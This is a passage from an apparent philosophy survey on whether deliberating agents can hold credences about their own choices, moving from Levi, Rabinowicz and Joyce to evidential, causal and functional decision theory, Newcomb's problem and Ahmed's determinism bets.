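But she also loses her probabilities for anything that depends on her choice. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, quote an example in which a man is choosing between Italy and Iraq for his holiday and knows that Iraq would worry his wife. Suppose he thinks she is 90% likely to worry if he goes to Iraq and 10% likely if he goes to Italy. If he also thought she was 30% likely to worry overall, his probability for going to Iraq would have to be 25%, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. So if he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for his wife's worrying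 either.

The example comes from Alan Hájek, the thesis's most thorough critic. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), he sorts the arguments for the thesis into four groups (agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory) and rejects them all. The betting arguments are the most precise, and the vacuity argument builds on them.

### Betting on one's own choice

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far she is prepared to act on it. The usual method is to use bets. Suppose a ticket pays 100 if it rains. If 30 is both the most a man would pay for it and the least he would sell it for, his probability for rain is 0.3.

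Suppose the ticket now pays out on the buyer's own choice. Option A is worth 10 to her and option B is worth 9, in the same units as the ticket. If she buys a ticket on B, she can collect by choosing B, but she gives up the extra 1 that A would have brought. With a ticket on A, she can collect without that loss.

| Ticket pays | Most she would pay for it on B | Implied probability of B | Most she would pay for it on A | Implied probability of A |
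|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 100 | 1 |

In every row the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and the probability of B changes with the size of the prize. Her buying and selling prices don't match either. She would sell the ticket on B for any amount, because she can then do A and never pay out. At 50, she would gladly either buy it or sell it. These prices reflect what she can do with a ticket and how much she prefers A to B, not any belief about which she will choose.

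Spohn put the point in terms of net gain. A is worth 1 more to her than B, so she will buy a ticket on B if its prize exceeds its price by more than 1. She will therefore pay 98 for a ticket that pays 100 but won't pay 9.80 for one that pays 10, although the odds are the same.

Rabinowicz objects that buying the ticket isn't the same as deciding to do B. Suppose she pays 98 for the ticket that pays 100 and is only 80% sure that she will then do B. She ends up with 9 + 100 − 98 = 11 if she does B and 10 − 98 = −88 if she does A. Her expected loss is 8.8, so she should refuse the ticket. Spohn's argument works only if she is certain that she will act rationally after buying the ticket. But if she is certain of that and can work out which option is rational, she is also certain of what she will do, which even the milder ban on certainty rules out.

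Rabinowicz then repairs the argument so that it doesn't need certainty. When somebody offers her the ticket on B, she becomes more likely to do B, because she will probably buy the ticket and then want to win. The offer therefore changes the probability it was supposed to measure. But an offer made today on what she will do next Friday has the same effect, so the argument would also rule out probabilities for future choices, which Levi agrees people can predict. A supporter of the argument can avoid this problem by imagining that the agent forgets the ticket as soon as she buys it, so that it can't influence her on Friday. This doesn't work when she is making the choice at the same moment as the bet, because she has no time to forget.

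Rabinowicz accepts that a deliberator has no betting rate for her options, but he rejects the idea that a probability must be a betting rate. He says that when the offer of a bet would change a belief, the offer is a bad way to measure it, but the belief can still exist. Similarly, a thermometer may warm the drop of water it touches, but the drop had a temperature beforehand. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, the philosopher Jim Joyce gave much the same answer in 2002. He said the bets show that such probabilities are hard to measure, not that they are incoherent.

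Rabinowicz also describes a bet that could in theory measure these probabilities. The deliberator agrees to a price for a ticket on B before she knows whether she will have to buy it or sell it. If she has no idea which it will be, the agreement gives her no reason either to do B or to avoid it. Suppose she thinks she is 20% likely to do B, and the ticket pays 100 if she does. At a price of 30, she would lose 10 on average as a buyer and gain 10 as a seller, so she refuses if she guards against the worst case. She breaks even in both roles only at a price of 20, so the price she accepts reveals her probability. Tossing a fair coin for the roles wouldn't work, because her average gain would then be zero at every price. She has to be so uncertain that she can't even say the roles are equally likely, and Rabinowicz admits that this hardly ever happens.

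### Levi's answer

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that Rabinowicz has changed the case. If the agent is offered the ticket while she is choosing, she has four options: A or B, each with or without the ticket. Choosing "B with the ticket" includes choosing to do B, so she can't doubt that she will do B. She could evaluate the ticket on its own only by treating her action as outside her control, and then she wouldn't be deliberating about it.

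He also says that critics have misread him as claiming that option credences are incoherent in themselves. His argument assumes that a person's probabilities are the ones she uses to calculate expected values, and so to set fair prices for bets. She may have another kind of probability for her options, but he calls it a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product that plays no part in her deliberation.

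Levi seems right that a bet offered while she is choosing becomes part of the choice. This only confirms that the price she would pay for the bet doesn't reveal a belief, which Rabinowicz accepts. They disagree about whether a belief can have a strength if she can't bet on it in the normal way. It can't if credence is defined by betting, as Ramsey defined it. Liu and Price agree that the thesis holds in Ramsey's model, but point out that it fails in other models that are easy to build. For example, the agent could carry a phone that predicts her choices from her past purchases and restaurant bookings, and the phone's probabilities could fill the gaps in her own.

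### Would the rules of choice have nothing to do?

Levi's own argument for the thesis uses only the ticket on the better option.

1. She would pay the full 100 for a ticket that pays 100 if she does A.
2. If the prices she would pay measure her beliefs, she is therefore certain that she will do A.
3. An option that she is certain she won't take isn't open to her.
4. So B isn't open to her, and A is her only option.

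The same reasoning applies to any choice. If a person has option credences, then the only options open to her are the best ones, so the rules of rational choice never exclude any of them. Levi sees no contradiction in this, but he thinks it would make the rules pointless, so he gives up option credences.

This is the vacuity argument. Step 2 is already doubtful, because by the same measure she is 99% sure that she will do B. Rabinowicz raises a similar difficulty about two equally good options. She would pay full price for a ticket on either, so by this measure she should be certain that she will choose each of them. Levi answers that nobody would pay full price for both tickets, and that she is certain only that she will choose one of the two. That is true, but she would still pay full price for either ticket if she could have just one, and the price of a single ticket is what measures her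 belief in the argument.

Rabinowicz adds that a person may be willing to do two things together but unwilling to do one of them alone. A motorist behind a slow lorry is happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Likewise, a person deliberating about A may be willing to do A and pay 100 for the ticket, but unwilling just to pay 100 for it.

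Step 3 repeats the argument from certainty, and the example of the woman who knows she will take the job she has always wanted is a good reason to doubt it. Even if the step were true of some choices, the rules of choice wouldn't become pointless whenever somebody was sure to follow them. The rules of spelling exclude "kat" even for a good speller who is certain that she will write "cat" with a c.

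### Do option credences do any work?

Spohn has a simpler argument that doesn't involve bets. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn thinks this argument is what makes the thesis so intuitive. A person compares her options by what would happen if she took each one. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 9, she should choose A whether she thinks she is 5% or 95% likely to choose it. Since her credences about which option she will choose don't affect the comparison, Spohn sees no sense in saying that she has any.

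Joyce agrees with the premise that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, but he would prevent it by keeping the probability of A out of the calculation of A's value. This doesn't require forbidding the agent from assigning a probability to A.

Rabinowicz argues that being useless is no reason for a belief to disappear. Suppose that on Monday the woman is 70% sure that she will take the job near her family, based on how she has made such decisions before. When she sits down to choose on Tuesday, she still remembers this evidence and has learned nothing that casts doubt on it. If the 70% estimate does no harm, it is hard to see why she should have to give it up.

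Rabinowicz also thinks option credences can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and the agent is unlikely to choose it anyway, she can save time by not considering it closely. This is sensible for a diner with a long menu, but an option she ignores because she is unlikely to choose it will stay unlikely however good it is. This resembles the proof-based agent's trouble with the ten-dollar bill. Requiring that the option also look unattractive reduces the risk of ignoring a good option, but her first impression can be wrong.

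His other example is Death in Damascus, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A traveller must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will wait in the city where he predicts the traveller will be. Suppose Death's predictions are right 90% of the time. If the traveller thinks he is 70% likely to go to Aleppo, he should think there is a 66% chance that Death will be there (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). Damascus then looks safer, so he leans towards it. But that makes Death more likely to be in Damascus, and Aleppo starts to look better. He can settle at 50%, where both cities look equally dangerous. This wavering is hard to describe without saying that his expectations about his own choice are changing.

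Joyce goes further and says that a deliberating person must have option credences. To regard an action as under her control, she must be certain that she would do it if she decided to. This certainty is a conditional probability, and Joyce argues that a person can't have it without also having probabilities for the decision and the action. Liu and Price reply that this follows only if every conditional probability is a ratio of unconditional ones. Ramsey thought that a person could have a degree of belief in q given p without having a definite degree of belief in p, if it was up to her to make p true. The woman with two job offers can say how likely she would be to enjoy each job without first saying how likely she is to take it.

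Joyce's other reason is a theory of deciding that, like Velleman's, treats an intention as partly a self-fulfilling belief. While a person deliberates, her confidence that she will decide on A goes up when A looks better than the alternatives and down when it looks worse. If A and B look equally good, she is equally confident of each. She has decided when she reaches certainty. On this theory, deliberating consists of adjusting option credences, so deliberation can't crowd them out. But Joyce can't use the theory against someone who thinks an intention isn't a belief at all.

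### Beliefs that come and go

If the thesis is true, the woman loses her 70% probability when she starts to deliberate and gains some other probability when she stops. Hájek complains, in passages that Liu and Price quote, that neither change follows the standard rule of updating probabilities on new evidence. He also imagines a diner who is 50% sure that he will order red wine at seven o'clock. According to a principle called Reflection, a person's probability now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. If the thesis is true, the diner will have no probability for red wine while he deliberates at seven, so he can't satisfy the principle now.

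Liu and Price reply that gaps of this kind are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. A constable who reports that she is 75% confident is misleading his superiors, since she no longer stands by that figure and doesn't yet have another. An airport arrivals board has the same kind of gap when it shows no time for a flight while its flaps are turning. Any thinker who takes time to update will have gaps, including some she can foresee, so Reflection can't be taken literally for her either.

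This shows that a gap needn't be a disaster, but the comparison is imperfect because Miss Marple has new evidence and the woman choosing a job may have none. The gap in Miss Marple's opinions may also be smaller than it looks. If the butler brings her tea in the garden, she has to decide whether to drink it, and she will rely on some rough idea of how dangerous he is.

In another objection, Hájek imagines a person who reads a detailed file about somebody's situation, forms a view of what that person will choose, and then discovers that the file is about her. He says it would be odd if her opinion then vanished. She ought to be better placed than an onlooker to predict the choice, since she also knows her own will. To answer this, Liu and Price need to explain why deliberating differs from collecting evidence about oneself.

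### Looking through the question

One argument on this question draws on Richard Moran's work. If someone asks a woman whether she believed yesterday that it would rain, she tries to remember her state of mind, but if they ask whether she believes that it is raining now, she looks out of the window. She treats the question about her present belief as a question about the weather. Philosophers call this feature of present beliefs "transparency".

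Moran thinks the same holds for action. In normal cases, a person answers "What am I going to do now?" by considering what would be good to do. She then knows what she will do because she has decided it. She could also have investigated herself as a psychologist would, which is the usual method for somebody else's choice or for her own choice next year. According to Liu and Price, a person who is deliberating has set that method aside, and this is what is right about the crowding-out thesis.

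Liu and Price give the example of a guest house owner who asks a guest at breakfast whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. He answers the first question by placing an order and the second by making a forecast. After a week of wrong forecasts, she sarcastically asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order it today. Liu and Price argue that she has asked the same question twice, because once he is deciding about today's toast, he has no forecast separate from that decision.

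Liu and Price also claim that Joyce's view is nearly the same as Levi's. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents are free to believe what they want about their own actions, a freedom he calls "evidential autonomy". A person who sees herself as free need not match her beliefs about her present choice to the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision will supply its own evidence. Levi thinks she makes no prediction until she has formed an intention, while Joyce thinks forming the intention is a special kind of prediction that past evidence doesn't constrain. Liu and Price conclude that the two differ mainly about whether to call the intention a belief.

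This is a fair account of how close Joyce and Levi are, but Liu and Price want to strengthen Joyce's claim. Joyce says that a deliberator *may* ignore the evidence about what she will do, while Liu and Price say that she has already set it aside and can't use it. Transparency doesn't seem to establish this. It explains why a forecast can't settle what she should do, since that is a question about reasons, but she may still have a forecast. The woman in Hieronymi's example, whose best friend predicts that she will adopt a child, believes the forecast throughout and still has to find her own reasons.

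Liu and Price could answer that this belief is only a record of an earlier state, like a prediction stored on a phone. They accept that a person may remember an earlier forecast and act on the memory, for example to prove herself right. But if every surviving forecast counts as a mere record, the thesis is true because of how they use the word "credence". They acknowledge this and say that many disputes over the thesis are verbal.

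"Deliberation" is just as ambiguous. Someone who spends three days deciding whether to go to a dinner can tell the host on the first day that she will probably come, and the host can sensibly buy food on that basis. In the everyday sense, she is deliberating the whole time, and she has an option credence that is useful to the host. Levi could reply that on the first day her final choice is still in the future, so she may predict it. But then the thesis applies only to the moment when she makes up her mind, and it rules out much less than it appeared to.

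### Being up to oneself

Vavova thinks Hájek overlooks the main reason people find the thesis attractive. In a case she takes from Berislav Marušić, someone is deciding whether to train for a marathon and has kept about 30% of her past exercise resolutions. If she believes she will succeed, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably fail, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to run. Most serious promises, such as marriage vows, raise the same problem.

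In a second version, she would certainly keep up the training, but the race admits runners by lottery and she has a 30% chance of getting a place. Vavova concludes that the runner should treat the same number differently in the two cases, because she can decide not to give up but can't decide to win the lottery.

Hájek classes arguments like this as agency arguments and answers that they prove too much. A bookmaker doesn't insult her free will by offering odds on her running, so she doesn't insult it by agreeing with his odds. Vavova replies that the bookmaker does ignore the deliberator's agency, but that this is harmless because he only wants to know what will happen, while the deliberator wants to know what to do.

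Unlike Levi, Vavova doesn't want the runner to give up her 30% estimate. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can plan around those odds, while one who ignores them may try to quit during a stressful month with nobody to help him. Vavova thinks the problem arises mainly with difficult actions and doubts that choosing a wine raises it at all.

Vavova's suggestions for making this precise are less convincing. One is that the runner should be more than 30% confident in the first case because keeping up the training is up to her. But her past resolutions were also up to her, and she kept only 30% of them, so the figure already takes this into account. The other is that a record of past behaviour is weaker evidence than the known odds of a lottery, so the runner should hold the 30% less firmly. That may well be true, but it is just as true for the bookmaker, so it doesn't explain what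 is special about deliberating. Vavova calls both suggestions sketches. It might be better to leave the number alone and say, as Hieronymi does, that it is the answer to a different question.

### What decision theory would lose

Levi thinks the crowding-out thesis rules out several well-known theories, and Rabinowicz thinks most of them can be repaired. In Richard Jeffrey's version of evidential decision theory, a person has probabilities for all propositions, including those about her own actions, which can't be right if the thesis is true. Rabinowicz suggests keeping only the probabilities of outcomes given actions, since the theory needs no other probabilities to rank the actions. Levi agrees that this would work but says the result is no longer Jeffrey's theory.

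Causal decision theory is harder to repair. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) describes it as a theory in which an agent weighs the ways outcomes might depend on her actions by how probable each one is. In Death in Damascus, these are probabilities of where Death is waiting. Because Death's location depends statistically on the traveller's choice, the traveller can't assign a probability to Death's location without also assigning one to his own choice. If he can't assign a probability to his choice, he can't assign one to Death's location, and the theory gives him no advice.

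Levi makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. Authors often say that the agent is 99% likely to do whatever the predictor has predicted. To work out how likely the closed box is to be full if she takes only that box, she also needs a probability for each prediction. If she thinks each prediction is 50% likely, she must also think she is 50% likely to take one box. Levi concludes that such puzzles aren't proper decision problems. An author can avoid the difficulty for evidential theorists by saying directly that the box is 99% likely to be full if she takes only that one. Causal theorists would still want to know how likely it is to be full, whatever she does.

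Jeffrey's notion of ratifiability may not require a person to give probabilities to her own options, although it seems to. A choice is ratifiable if a person who supposed that she had settled on it would still find it at least as good as the alternatives. In Death in Damascus, neither city is ratifiable, because the traveller prefers Damascus if he supposes that he has settled on Aleppo, and vice versa. He has to reason from each supposition in turn, but he doesn't have to say how likely either one is. A model of his wavering between the cities does need actual credences about his options, because it represents the wavering as changes in those credences from one stage to the next.

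Levi says that the thesis also undermines the assumption, common among decision theorists, that making a series of choices is equivalent to choosing one complete plan at the start. For example, if Professor Procrastinate decides only whether to accept the review, writing it is a later choice, so the thesis allows him to predict that he won't do it. If he instead chooses among complete plans, "accept and write" is one of his present options, and the thesis no longer allows him to predict whether he will write. He could sensibly refuse the invitation in the first case and accept it in the second.

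In game theory, common knowledge of rationality conflicts with the ban on certainty, and so with the crowding-out thesis. Rabinowicz's weaker assumption about the other players' rationality avoids both conflicts. Robert Aumann's 1987 argument for "correlated equilibrium" is a more serious problem for the crowding-out thesis. He assumes that the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions. Two drivers at a crossroads might both think it 50% likely that the first will go and the second stop, and 50% likely that the reverse will happen. The first driver then thinks she is 50% likely to go, because each combination includes her own action.

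Rabinowicz says he doesn't know whether Aumann's result could hold without this assumption. A supporter of the thesis might say that the shared probabilities describe what the drivers think before they reach the crossroads. Levi allows predictions of that kind, but the drivers would have to give them up when they start to decide at the crossroads.

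## Can an agent compare its options while knowing which one it will take?

An agent that is certain it will take the five gets 0/0 when it tries to value the ten. The 0/0 comes from one method of valuing an action, which is to suppose that the agent takes it and work out what else is then likely. If other methods work, an agent may need to be ignorant of its decision only because it uses this one.

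### Two formulas

The method that leads to 0/0 belongs to evidential decision theory. The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ u × P(U()=u | A()=a)

where the bar means "given that". This is the earlier sum for the ten in general form. It divides by the action's probability, so V(a) exists only if P(A()=a) is above 0.

In causal decision theory, the agent first lists the possible states of the world. A state covers everything that matters to the outcome and that the action doesn't affect. If u(a, s) is the utility of action a in state s, the value of a is

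C(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

The sum runs over states, and the probability of a doesn't appear in it.

Suppose the agent is certain it will take the five, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the ten is a worthless forgery. Taking the five yields 5 whether or not the ten is forged, so C(5) is 5. Taking the ten yields 10 if it is real and nothing if it is forged, so C(10) is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. V(5) is also 5, but V(10) is 0/0.

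After this calculation, the agent takes the ten, so it was wrong to be certain that it would take the five. But if the chance of a forgery were 60%, C(10) would be 4, and the agent could be certain of taking the five throughout. An agent that follows causal theory can compare its options while certain that it will take one of them, and it can stay certain as long as it calculates that option to be the best.

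Evidential theorists don't have to accept the 0/0 either. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, points out that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have held that an action with probability 0 can still have an evidential value. Evidential theorists can treat the probability of Y given X as a basic quantity instead of a fraction. The agent could then be 90% confident of getting 10 given that it takes the ten, while certain that it won't take it. But almost nothing constrains that figure. P(X and Y) must equal P(X) times P(Y | X), which is true for any value of P(Y | X) when P(X) and P(X and Y) are both 0. An agent that was certain of getting nothing, given that it took the ten, would also satisfy this rule, and it would take the five.

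Schwarz makes a related point about "will" and "would". Someone who takes all the facts into account can sensibly ask what *would* happen if she did something she doesn't in fact do. But it arguably makes no sense for her to ask what *will* happen if she does it, because the facts already include that she doesn't. Evidential theory needs an answer to the "will" question, and causal theory to the "would" question.

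### Setting the action from outside

One way to work out what would happen is Judea Pearl's method of interventions. It uses a causal graph, a diagram whose nodes represent factors and whose arrows run from causes to effects. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, the agent finds the node for its own action, removes every arrow leading into that node, and sets the node to the action it wants to evaluate. It then follows the remaining arrows to calculate the expected utility.

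Suppose the agent knows that its code will make it take the five. To evaluate taking the ten, it removes the arrow from its code to its action and sets the action to "ten". Its knowledge of its code is still true in the altered graph but no longer implies anything about the action, so there is no contradiction from which a spurious conditional could follow.

Interventions also help with faulty hardware. In the earlier example, the agent had a 0.001 chance of taking the ten, always because of a fault that made it likely to drop the bill, so V(10) was only 2. If the agent instead sets the action to "ten" from outside, the probability of a fault stays at 0.001, and the value of taking the ten is 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 2 = 9.992.

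Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which the evidential formula costs an agent money. A trading program will lose $150 million if there is a scandal at a company it has invested in. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She asks the program for $100 million only if there is no scandal and it will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't pay, and her message explains this. Once the program has the message, paying implies that there is no scandal and that it loses $100 million, while refusing implies that there is a scandal and that it loses $150 million. An evidential program therefore pays, although paying has no effect on the scandal. A program that uses interventions can know that it will refuse and still work out both values. It infers from the message that there is a scandal, so refusing costs $150 million and paying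 would cost $250 million.

The method depends on having a suitable graph. A computer's action comes from a huge number of transistors, and Soares and Fallenstein see no obvious way to combine these into a single node. For example, if some actions take more computation and might make the agent overheat, a graph that leaves out the transistors may also leave out that risk.

### Knowing what the predictor knows

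In Newcomb's problem, an agent that knows its own action and the predictor's accuracy also has a good idea of what is in the closed box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the causal formula gives these values:

| The agent is certain it will take | Probability that the closed box is full | C(one box) | C(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
| both boxes | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

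Taking both boxes is better by 1,000 in each row, so an agent that starts out certain of taking one box will change its mind, while one that is certain of taking both can stay certain. If the predictor is never wrong, the values are 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 in the top row, and 0 and 1,000 in the bottom row. The agent is certain that nobody gets 1,001,000 or 0, but it can still use these numbers to compare its options, because an intervention changes the action without changing the prediction.

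The probabilities of the states in this table depend on what the agent expects to do, which is why Joyce argued against Levi that causal decision theory needs credences about which option the agent will take. Certainty is an extreme case of such a credence. In Death in Damascus, the traveller can't stay certain that he will go to one city, because the other then looks safer. But he can still compare the two cities while he is certain.

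Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that knowing the consequences of one's choice in advance creates no new problems for causal theory. He thinks some of the supposed problems are old ones, and others are problems for theories of what it is to suppose that one acts differently.

Supposing a different action by intervention gives an odd result in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program. An agent that is certain both programs will cooperate still expects a payoff of 3 from defecting, which it could get only if two identical programs returned different answers. Soares and Fallenstein object that causal decision theory leaves out this logical link between the two actions because neither action causes the other.

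### Putting another program in the agent's place

Suppose the world program takes the agent's program as an input, so that U(X) is what the world returns when program X replaces the agent's program. With the two bills, U("return five") is 5 and U("return ten") is 10. Both are facts about programs that exist, and neither starts from a false premise. An agent can use them to compare the bills even if it has proved that it will take the five.

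This is the program substitution that Benson-Tilsen mentions and sets aside. It gives the right values when the payoff depends only on what the program returns. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, substituting "return one box" in both of U's calls gives 1,000,000, and substituting "return both" gives 1,000. The agent therefore takes one box without needing a chicken rule.

Now suppose the predictor contains its own version of the agent, written in different code that returns the same answer. Substitution doesn't change that version. If it returns "one box", the closed box is full, and the substituted programs get 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,001,000 for taking both. If it returns "both", they get 0 and 1,000. The causal formula gave the same values for a perfect predictor, and they again favour taking both boxes.

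This is why Benson-Tilsen prefers conditionals about A's own output, which also reach any copy that the agent can recognise by deduction.

Fallenstein distinguishes two kinds of counterfactual. A physical counterfactual describes what would happen if a different program replaced the agent, while a logical counterfactual describes what would happen if the same program returned something else. They give different answers in the "evil" worlds mentioned earlier. Suppose one of these worlds contains a copy of A, and pays 10 to any program that picks a different bill from the copy and nothing to the rest. If A takes the five, the program "return ten" would get 10 in its place. But if A itself took the ten, the copy would take it too, and A would still get nothing.

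So A has failed by the physical standard but not by the logical one. The right standard seems to depend on who is choosing. Designers who can send any program into the world should send one that disagrees with A, but A doesn't have that option.

Fallenstein also cites a theorem that meets the physical standard. If a world's payoff provably depends only on the action, then provability-logic agents that reason in PA+n get the best possible result in that world once n is large enough. Each increase in n gives a different agent, so a world that is evil to one agent needn't be evil to the next.

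### Supposing the impossible

If A's code returns the five, "A returns the ten" is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. A conditional with such an impossible premise is called a counterpossible. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, think a good decision theory has to reason about counterpossibles.

Some counterpossibles do seem to make sense. Most mathematicians believe that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. If they were wrong, the encryption that protects the internet would fail, and this would still seem true after somebody proved that P ≠ NP. But in ordinary logic everything follows from a falsehood, so it would be just as true that the encryption would be fine if P = NP.

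One of the two attempts adds a node for the agent's algorithm to Pearl's graph, with arrows to everything that depends on the algorithm's output. The agent then sets this node instead of its physical action. Suppose its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and defecting has one of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. As with Pearl's interventions, the calculation is the same whether or not the agent already knows it will cooperate.

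But somebody has to draw the graph, and Soares and Fallenstein don't know how to do this when, for example, the opponent is written in another programming language. They also don't know which other algorithms should change along with the agent's, such as those of people who rely on a rough model of it. Their other approach, searching for proofs, has the problems already described. They concede that no satisfactory method exists yet and that it may not even be meaningful to ask which laws of logic would fail.

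Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares build functional decision theory on the same idea. According to Schwarz, who reviewed their paper for a philosophy journal, an agent that follows the theory considers what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box, and what would happen if it recommended taking both. A different recommendation would also have led to a different prediction, so the agent takes one box. The recommendation is the output of a mathematical function, so only one of these suppositions is mathematically possible. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to calculate probabilities under the impossible ones.

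Schwarz has three worries about this gap. Mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it, and they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent did the same, it could conclude that any recommendation leads to any outcome, which would bring back spurious counterfactuals. It might also stop having coherent probabilities, since it would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which imply that its supposition is false. And it's unclear what else the supposition would change. If supposing a different answer to one problem changed the theory's answers to others, the agent might choose an action in one problem because of the benefits of a different action in another.

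Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't instead suppose something ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box in this situation". Such agents are possible, so the supposition isn't contradictory. They may not follow functional decision theory, but he doesn't see why that matters.

Schwarz's supposition seems enough for Newcomb's problem if the predictor studied the agent, because the predictor would have found something different in a different kind of agent. It's less useful when two agents run the same algorithm but have no common history. Supposing "I am the kind of agent who cooperates" doesn't change what I suppose about the other agent. For a program, the supposition is close to "the program in my place is one that cooperates". That is program substitution, and both methods fail to account for the same copies.

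Schwarz wouldn't count this as a loss, since he thinks it is rational to defect against a twin and to take both boxes. He also gives an example in which reaching every copy looks like a mistake. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist, even miserably. So the theory recommends that he have children. An ordinary supposition about what kind of person he is wouldn't change what his father did.

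### When the past has settled the choice

Causal theory may require impossible suppositions if the agent believes in determinism, even though she holds the state fixed and varies only the action. If the past and the laws of nature settle what she does, no possible world has the same past, the same laws and a different action. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has used this to construct bets on which following causal theory seems to lead to bad choices. Schwarz calls these bets a powerful challenge in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*.

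Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, presents one of the bets as follows. A woman who is certain of determinism can raise her arm or keep it down. Let D be the claim that yesterday's state of the world, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she keeps it down. Her payoffs in dollars are:

| | D is true | D is false |
|---|---|---|
| She raises her arm | 10 | −1 |
| She keeps it down | 1 | −10 |

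She can't affect D, so it counts as a state. If its probability is p, raising her arm is worth 11p − 1 and keeping it down is worth 11p − 10. Raising it is better by 9, whatever p is. But D is true exactly when she keeps her arm down, so she is sure to lose a dollar if she raises it and win one if she doesn't. Ahmed and Kment think she should keep it down, and evidential theory implies the same. An agent who follows causal theory can be certain throughout that she will raise her arm and lose.

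In Ahmed's other bet, which is about the laws of nature, someone confident that a deterministic theory L is true must affirm or deny it, and wants only to speak truly. On the standard account of "would", if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have broken the laws. Suppose L is true and she affirms it. If she had denied it, L would have been false and her denial true. By this reasoning, denying L is never worse than affirming it. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that she should then deny Newtonian physics however confident she is of it. They blame the standard account of "would", not causal decision theory itself. McNamara (2024), in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism*, also traces the counterexamples to that account.

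A different account keeps the laws and lets the past vary. It handles both of Ahmed's bets, but Kment shows that it fails on a similar bet about what the laws imply, given how yesterday actually was. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (2023) offers an account on which no law would have been broken and the universe would have started in the same way. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, isn't convinced. Holding both the laws and the start of the universe fixed helps with the bet on the laws, because L stays true whether she affirms or denies it. But D stays fixed too, so she still raises her arm. Kment makes the same criticism of a similar proposal that draws on work by Daniel Nolan.

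Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, defend causal theory even for agents who take determinism seriously. According to Kment, they propose that the woman ignore any outcome of an action if she is certain that the laws rule out that action and outcome together. She can't lawfully raise her arm and win, so she ignores that outcome and keeps her arm down. Kment replies by adding a coin toss from yesterday that had a 40% chance of heads. She now wins $1 by raising her arm if D is true *or* the coin landed heads, and by keeping it down if D is true *and* the coin landed tails. Either action can now lawfully lead to winning or losing, so she ignores nothing, and the causal formula again favours raising her arm. Yet she would win 40% of the time by raising it and 60% of the time by keeping it down.

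Joyce thinks that an agent has no real choice if her action is determined, so she should compare her options on the assumption that it isn't determined. Kment objects with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should bet against determinism even if she is almost certain that it is true.

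In Kment's own theory, an agent holds fixed everything her decision doesn't affect, and evaluates each action on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. Raising her arm is compatible with them only if D is false, so raising it is worth −1 and keeping it down is worth 1. The theory gives the same values as the evidential formula if she is certain that facts beyond her influence settle her action, and the same values as the causal formula if she is certain that they don't. Otherwise, the value of an action is a weighted average of the two.

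The theory has a surprising result. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the closed box is 50% likely to be full. If she is certain that the past doesn't quite settle her choice, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000, even if she thinks the past makes one of the choices 99.99% likely. If she is instead certain that the past does settle her choice, the values jump to 990,000 and 11,000, and she takes one box. Kment replies that her confidence in a full box, given that the past allows her to take one box, also jumps, from 0.5 to 0.99. This explains the jump in value, but it's still strange that so small a change in her view of the past should matter so much.

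Kment's theory also brings back the division by zero. If an agent is certain both that the past and the laws settle its action and that it will take the five, it must give probability 0 to the claim that they allow it to take the ten. But it has to assume that claim to evaluate the ten, so the ten's value is again undefined unless conditional probabilities are basic. With the causal formula, the same agent could compare the two bills, though it would also raise its arm in Ahmed's bet.
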